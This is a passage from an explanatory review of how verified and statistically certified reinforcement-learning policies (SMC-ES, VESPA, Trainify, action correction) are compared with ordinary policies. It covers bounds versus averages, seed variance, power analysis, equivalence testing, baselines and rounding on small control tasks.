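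Curcio and colleagues say that their procedure requires "well over 1000" successes. The extra tests are useful because the method may check many candidates before accepting one. If ten bad candidates each faced 459 tests, the chance that at least one passed could reach almost 10%. With 1,000 tests per candidate, the method could check about 230 candidates and keep the chance of accepting a bad one below 1%.

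The 1% allowance is large by the standards of the earlier methods. The VIPER tree that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled start states would almost certainly pass the test. Curcio and colleagues claim that their policy keeps Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, from ever falling, whatever its initial state, but their test can't establish this.

Because the test treats the policy as a black box, it can also certify ordinary policies without changing them. Curcio and colleagues ran a safety-only version on seven published policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and four passed. The statistical guarantee did not reduce the performance of those four.

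SMC-ES obtained the following bounds on two tasks related to CartPole, in which a cart balances either one pole or two poles joined end to end:

| Task | Return bound | Return bound with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000.00 | 1,000.00 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,358.94 | 9,358.77 |

Both results are close to the best possible. The single pendulum task gives 1 point per step for up to 1,000 steps. In Gymnasium, a motionless, upright double pendulum receives 9.36 points per step, or 9,360 over an episode. Requiring the bound therefore reduces the reward by at most about 1 point in 99% of episodes.

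The noise test was mild for these tasks. Curcio and colleagues multiplied each sensor reading by a random factor with a standard deviation of 1%, so readings near zero had almost no error. A tilt of 0.05 radians would typically be off by 0.0005. They also added noise to the control force, with a standard deviation of 1% of its range.

The paper leaves the pendulum tasks out of its comparison with other methods because they are easy and one of the main competitors doesn't report results on them. On the harder tasks, it compares its bounds with average scores from other papers. On Hopper, for example, its bound of 3,763 ranks third, behind published averages of 4,104 and 4,075. Training on Hopper took 7.5 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 2,900 hours on one. The reinforcement learning baselines took 4 to 18 hours on a single graphics card.

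### Comparing a bound with an average

These methods bound different quantities, and none of the bounds is the average return that most papers report.

| Method | What the bound limits | Errors covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward martingales | average return from a given start state | random noise with a known distribution |
| Policy smoothing | average return over random episodes | any errors within a total budget |
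| CROP, percentile bound | median or another percentile | any errors within a limit per reading |
| CROP, search | lowest return from a given start state | any errors within a limit per reading |
| SMC-ES | return in at least 99% of episodes | random start states and noise |

The measured performance cost can depend heavily on whether we compare averages or bounds, as an invented CartPole example shows. Policy A scores 500 in 98% of episodes and 100 in the rest, for an average of 492. Policy B scores 450 in half of its episodes and 490 in the other half, for an average of 470. The highest lower bound that holds in at least 99% of episodes is 100 for A and 450 for B. With A as the baseline, B's performance cost is 22 if we compare averages, 42 if we compare B's bound with A's average, and −350 if we compare the two bounds.

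Returns on Pendulum vary widely with the start position, so comparing a policy's bound with its own average return would make even an ordinary policy appear to lose reward. The baseline in the comparison with Reintrainer averaged −143, but the return that 99% of its episodes reach would be far lower.

A low bound can therefore reflect a weak policy, difficult start states, a strong adversary or a loose proof. To separate these causes, a study would need both the average return and the certified bound for each policy, obtained with the same method. Curcio and colleagues tested the published policies only for safety, but they could have provided this comparison by also testing them for a minimum return.

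## How far the comparisons can be trusted

Most comparisons between guaranteed and ordinary policies come from the developers of the guarantee. They chose the tasks, baselines, settings and number of repetitions, so the test designs deserve scrutiny. The table covers four main studies. Three of them appeared earlier, and the fourth is a benchmark in which Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of correcting a policy's unsafe actions while it runs.

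| Study | Run by | Policies trained from scratch | Test episodes | Baseline | Start states covered | Horizon | Exact dynamics known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainify | Jin and colleagues, its developers | 1 per method and network | 100 | DQN or DDPG | no figures given | unlimited, or n steps on CartPole and Tora | yes |
| VESPA, CartPole | König and colleagues, its developers | 12 | 30 | original trees, and a control without counterexamples | all standard starts | 200 steps | yes |
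| VESPA, Mountain Car | König and colleagues, its developers | 6 | 30 | as on CartPole | all standard starts | 200 steps | yes |
| Action correction, pendulum | Krasowski and colleagues, developers of one of the methods | 10 per algorithm | 30 | TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO | a precomputed safe set | whole episode | yes, apart from bounded disturbances |
| SMC-ES | Curcio and colleagues, its developers | 1 reported per task | over 1,000 | scores from other papers | random standard starts | whole episode | no, simulator only |

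The other studies described earlier trained between one and 20 policies per method.

### Score ceilings

Two CartPole policies can both score 500 and still fail at very different rates. Suppose one drops the pole once in 100,000 steps on average and the other once in 10 million. A test of 100 episodes covers 50,000 steps, so the less reliable policy has about a 61% chance of a perfect score. This problem arises in practice, since VESPA's verifier found no 200-step proof for some high-scoring trees.

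The pendulum benchmark in the table has a similar ceiling. The highest possible score is 0, and most of the policies, with or without action correction, averaged between −0.06 and −0.10, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. Krasowski and colleagues used a simulated quadrotor for their main comparison because it showed the differences more clearly.

A ceiling also makes statistical tests uninformative. If every policy scores 500, the standard deviation is zero and no test can detect a difference between the methods. Longer episodes, a tighter limit on the pole's angle or a count of failures over millions of steps would separate the policies better.

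### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random network weights and involves random actions, both determined by a number called the seed. Changing the seed can produce a much better or worse policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained ten policies on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). This was one of 126 possible splits, so it shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

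*GzDRL* (2026), which presents a training framework for simulated robots, reports results for five policies trained with different seeds on a hovering task. Their final returns had a standard deviation of 7% of the average. Five runs with the same seed produced identical policies, so repeating a run with its original seed checks the software but doesn't show how the method would perform with other seeds. Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 4% to 20% of the average.

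Running more test episodes doesn't solve this problem. If a study trains N policies and tests each for M episodes, the variance of the overall average is

σ_train²/N + σ_episode²/(N·M)

where σ_train is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_episode the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Suppose these are 5 and 10 steps on Mountain Car. One policy tested for 100 episodes gives an average with a standard error of 5.1 steps. Increasing the test to 10,000 episodes reduces this only to 5.0. Ten policies tested for ten episodes each give a standard error of 1.9, with no more testing than in the original design.

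The same issue affects VESPA's 48 CartPole runs per method, which started from only 12 independently trained policies. After fine-tuning, the average return was 423 with counterexamples and 477 without, with standard deviations of 108 and 58. If all 48 runs count as independent, the difference of 54 points is about three standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If only the 12 original policies count, it is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The right figure is probably between the two. Comparing the returns of each pair of runs that started from the same tree would help, but König and colleagues report paired results only for the number of verified steps.

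Choosing among seeds can make equally good methods appear different. The best of five runs of the same method will on average score 1.16 standard deviations above that method's mean, so a method represented by its best run will appear better by about that much than an equally good method represented by a typical run. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several codebases include tools for finding the best seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can introduce the same bias without realising it, because trying many seeds amounts to making many comparisons.

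### How many policies a comparison needs

Power analysis estimates how many training runs a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Let d be the true difference between two methods divided by the standard deviation between training runs. The number of policies per method is then approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

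| Difference, in standard deviations | Policies per method |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 |

Correcting for small samples adds about one policy to the first two rows. With five policies per method, the chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation is about 12%.

On Mountain Car, Trainify's smaller network averaged a return of −112 and its baseline averaged −116, a difference of 4 steps. If the standard deviation between training runs were 7% of the return, as on the hovering task, it would be about 8 steps. Detecting a 4-step difference reliably would then take 63 policies per method, and Jin and colleagues trained one. The spread on Mountain Car may well be different, but nobody can estimate it from a single policy.

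### Testing for equivalence

When a test finds no significant difference, the methods may be equally good, or the study may have been too small. To show that a guarantee costs practically nothing, researchers need an equivalence test:

1. Before the experiment, choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. On Mountain Car this might be 5 steps.
2. Train several policies with each method and calculate the average return of each policy.
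3. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the methods.
4. Conclude that the methods are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out both a loss and a gain larger than the margin.

Suppose a study trains five policies per method and measures an average performance loss of 1 step, with a standard deviation of 8 steps between runs. An ordinary test would show no significant difference, but the 90% interval for the loss runs from −8.4 to 10.4 steps, so the true loss could be twice the equivalence margin. With 50 policies per method and the same average and spread, the interval would run from −1.7 to 3.7 steps, and the result would support a claim of equivalence.

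If the true difference is zero, the number of policies per method needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

n = 17.1 × (standard deviation / margin)²

With a standard deviation of 8 steps and a margin of 5, the full equivalence test requires 44 policies per method. A researcher who only wants to rule out a loss can drop the other one-sided test, which reduces the number to 32. A stricter margin of 2 steps would require 274 for the full test.

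A non-significant result can still leave room for a large effect, as in *VESPA*'s test of pruning a tree (simplifying it without changing its actions) before fine-tuning. König and colleagues found no significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons and concluded that pruning had "no systematic effect". On CartPole, VESPA added an average of 31.9 verified steps to the pruned trees and 25.9 to the unpruned ones. If the 24 runs in each group are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 17 steps. The upper end is more than twice VESPA's whole advantage over its control, which was 7.5 steps.

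### Weak baselines

Comparing a safe method with a weak baseline understates the performance lost to its guarantee, sometimes by a lot. Among the published scores that Curcio and colleagues collected for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, DDPG has 4,549 and the newer algorithm TD7 has 10,133. A safe method that matched DDPG there would seem to lose no performance, but it would score less than half as much as TD7. The gap between the two algorithms is probably much smaller on Pendulum, but a comparison with DDPG alone can't show how small.

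Published scores for the same algorithm can differ widely. For SAC on the walking robot Humanoid, Curcio and colleagues list both 9,335 and 6,555. A guaranteed policy that scored 8,000 would have a performance cost of 1,335 against the higher figure and −1,445 against the lower one. Curcio and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to different versions of the task or to chance in training. They also argue that using other researchers' own scores presents the baselines at their strongest. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of choosing weak baselines, but a direct comparison would need new training runs on the same version of the task.

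Using the same settings for both methods is not always fair either. Jin and colleagues used the same network sizes, algorithms and number of training episodes for Trainify and its baselines, but settings that suit exact states may not suit boxes, and vice versa. They also don't say whether the number of episodes covers all of Trainify's rounds of refinement or only one. If it covers only one, a Trainify policy that needed several rounds had more training than its baseline.

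Some experimental choices make a guarantee appear to reduce performance more than it does. For CartPole, König and colleagues started from the version of each tree with the best return during its original training, but during fine-tuning they selected trees only by their verified steps. This change in selection may account for part of the drop in return.

### Matching the proof to the score

König and colleagues note that related proofs for the continuous Mountain Car covered only 15–30% of the standard start positions. Such partial coverage can distort the measured cost. Suppose a baseline on the discrete version averages −110 from every start, while a verified policy averages −105 from the 20% of starts its proof covers and −125 from the others. The verified policy's overall average is −121, so the measured cost is 11 steps, but on the covered starts it is 5 steps better than the baseline.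 Reporting both the overall average and the average over covered starts would avoid this confusion.

Time limits need the same care. For CartPole, Jin and colleagues state that the pole stays up for n steps but don't give n, so readers can't tell whether the proof covers the 500-step episodes used to score the policy.

Tasks with the same name can also differ. The pendulum in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues uses Gymnasium's reward rule, but its motor accepts commands up to 30 instead of 2, and their guarantee requires the pendulum to start inside a safe set computed in advance. Its typical score of −0.07 therefore can't be compared with Trainify's −131.

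### Rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a simulator follows its equations only approximately. In CartPole, these small errors can grow quickly because the pole is unstable. With Gymnasium's constants, a small difference in the pole's angle between two runs with the same actions roughly doubles every nine steps. Over 200 steps, a difference of a ten-millionth of a radian could grow past the pole's 12-degree limit. The policy will usually react before then, but a tiny difference can still change which action it takes.

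VESPA's verifier allows for this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the enclosures are slightly larger but still contain the exact result. Even so, the verification results differed between the pruned and unpruned versions of the original CartPole trees, which take the same actions. The verifier proved an average of 63.5 steps for one group and 64.1 for the other. König and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding near the boundaries between leaves.

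Rounding can also interfere with action projection, which corrects actions at run time by replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. That action usually lies on the edge of the safe set, so a small numerical error can put the system just outside the set, where the optimiser may find no safe action. Krasowski and colleagues ran into this problem and suggest aiming for a point slightly inside the edge. This would make the method more reliable but would also rule out some safe actions and might lower the return.

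### The case for small tasks

Small tasks have known equations, so researchers can rule out an inaccurate model as the reason for a failed proof. They can also simulate millions of start states to check whether a policy that lacks a proof actually fails.

Repeating the training also takes little computing time. On Mountain Car, one round of training and verification took about 333 seconds for Trainify's smaller network, and training the baseline took 297. If Trainify needed only one round, training 63 policies with each method would take about 11 hours on the same workstation. It would take about half an hour on B2 and about 61 hours on CartPole, mostly because of verification. Computing time therefore doesn't explain why so many studies of the small tasks trained only one policy per method.

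Krasowski and colleagues also argue that results on small tasks are likely to carry over to real systems, because engineers often verify a complex system through a simpler model with few variables. The model includes a disturbance term for everything it leaves out, and conformance checking tests it against behaviour recorded from the real system. This is a good reason to study verification on small models, although the recordings may not include every situation the system will operate in.

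The argument is weaker for performance cost, because experiments with exact equations have no modelling error and so may underestimate how much the same guarantee would reduce performance on a real machine. A less accurate model needs a larger disturbance term, which leaves the policy less room to act. Suppose a robot earns a reward equal to its position and must never go beyond 1. A provably safe policy can aim for 0.99 if the model's predictions are off by at most 0.01, but only for 0.8 if they can be off by 0.2.
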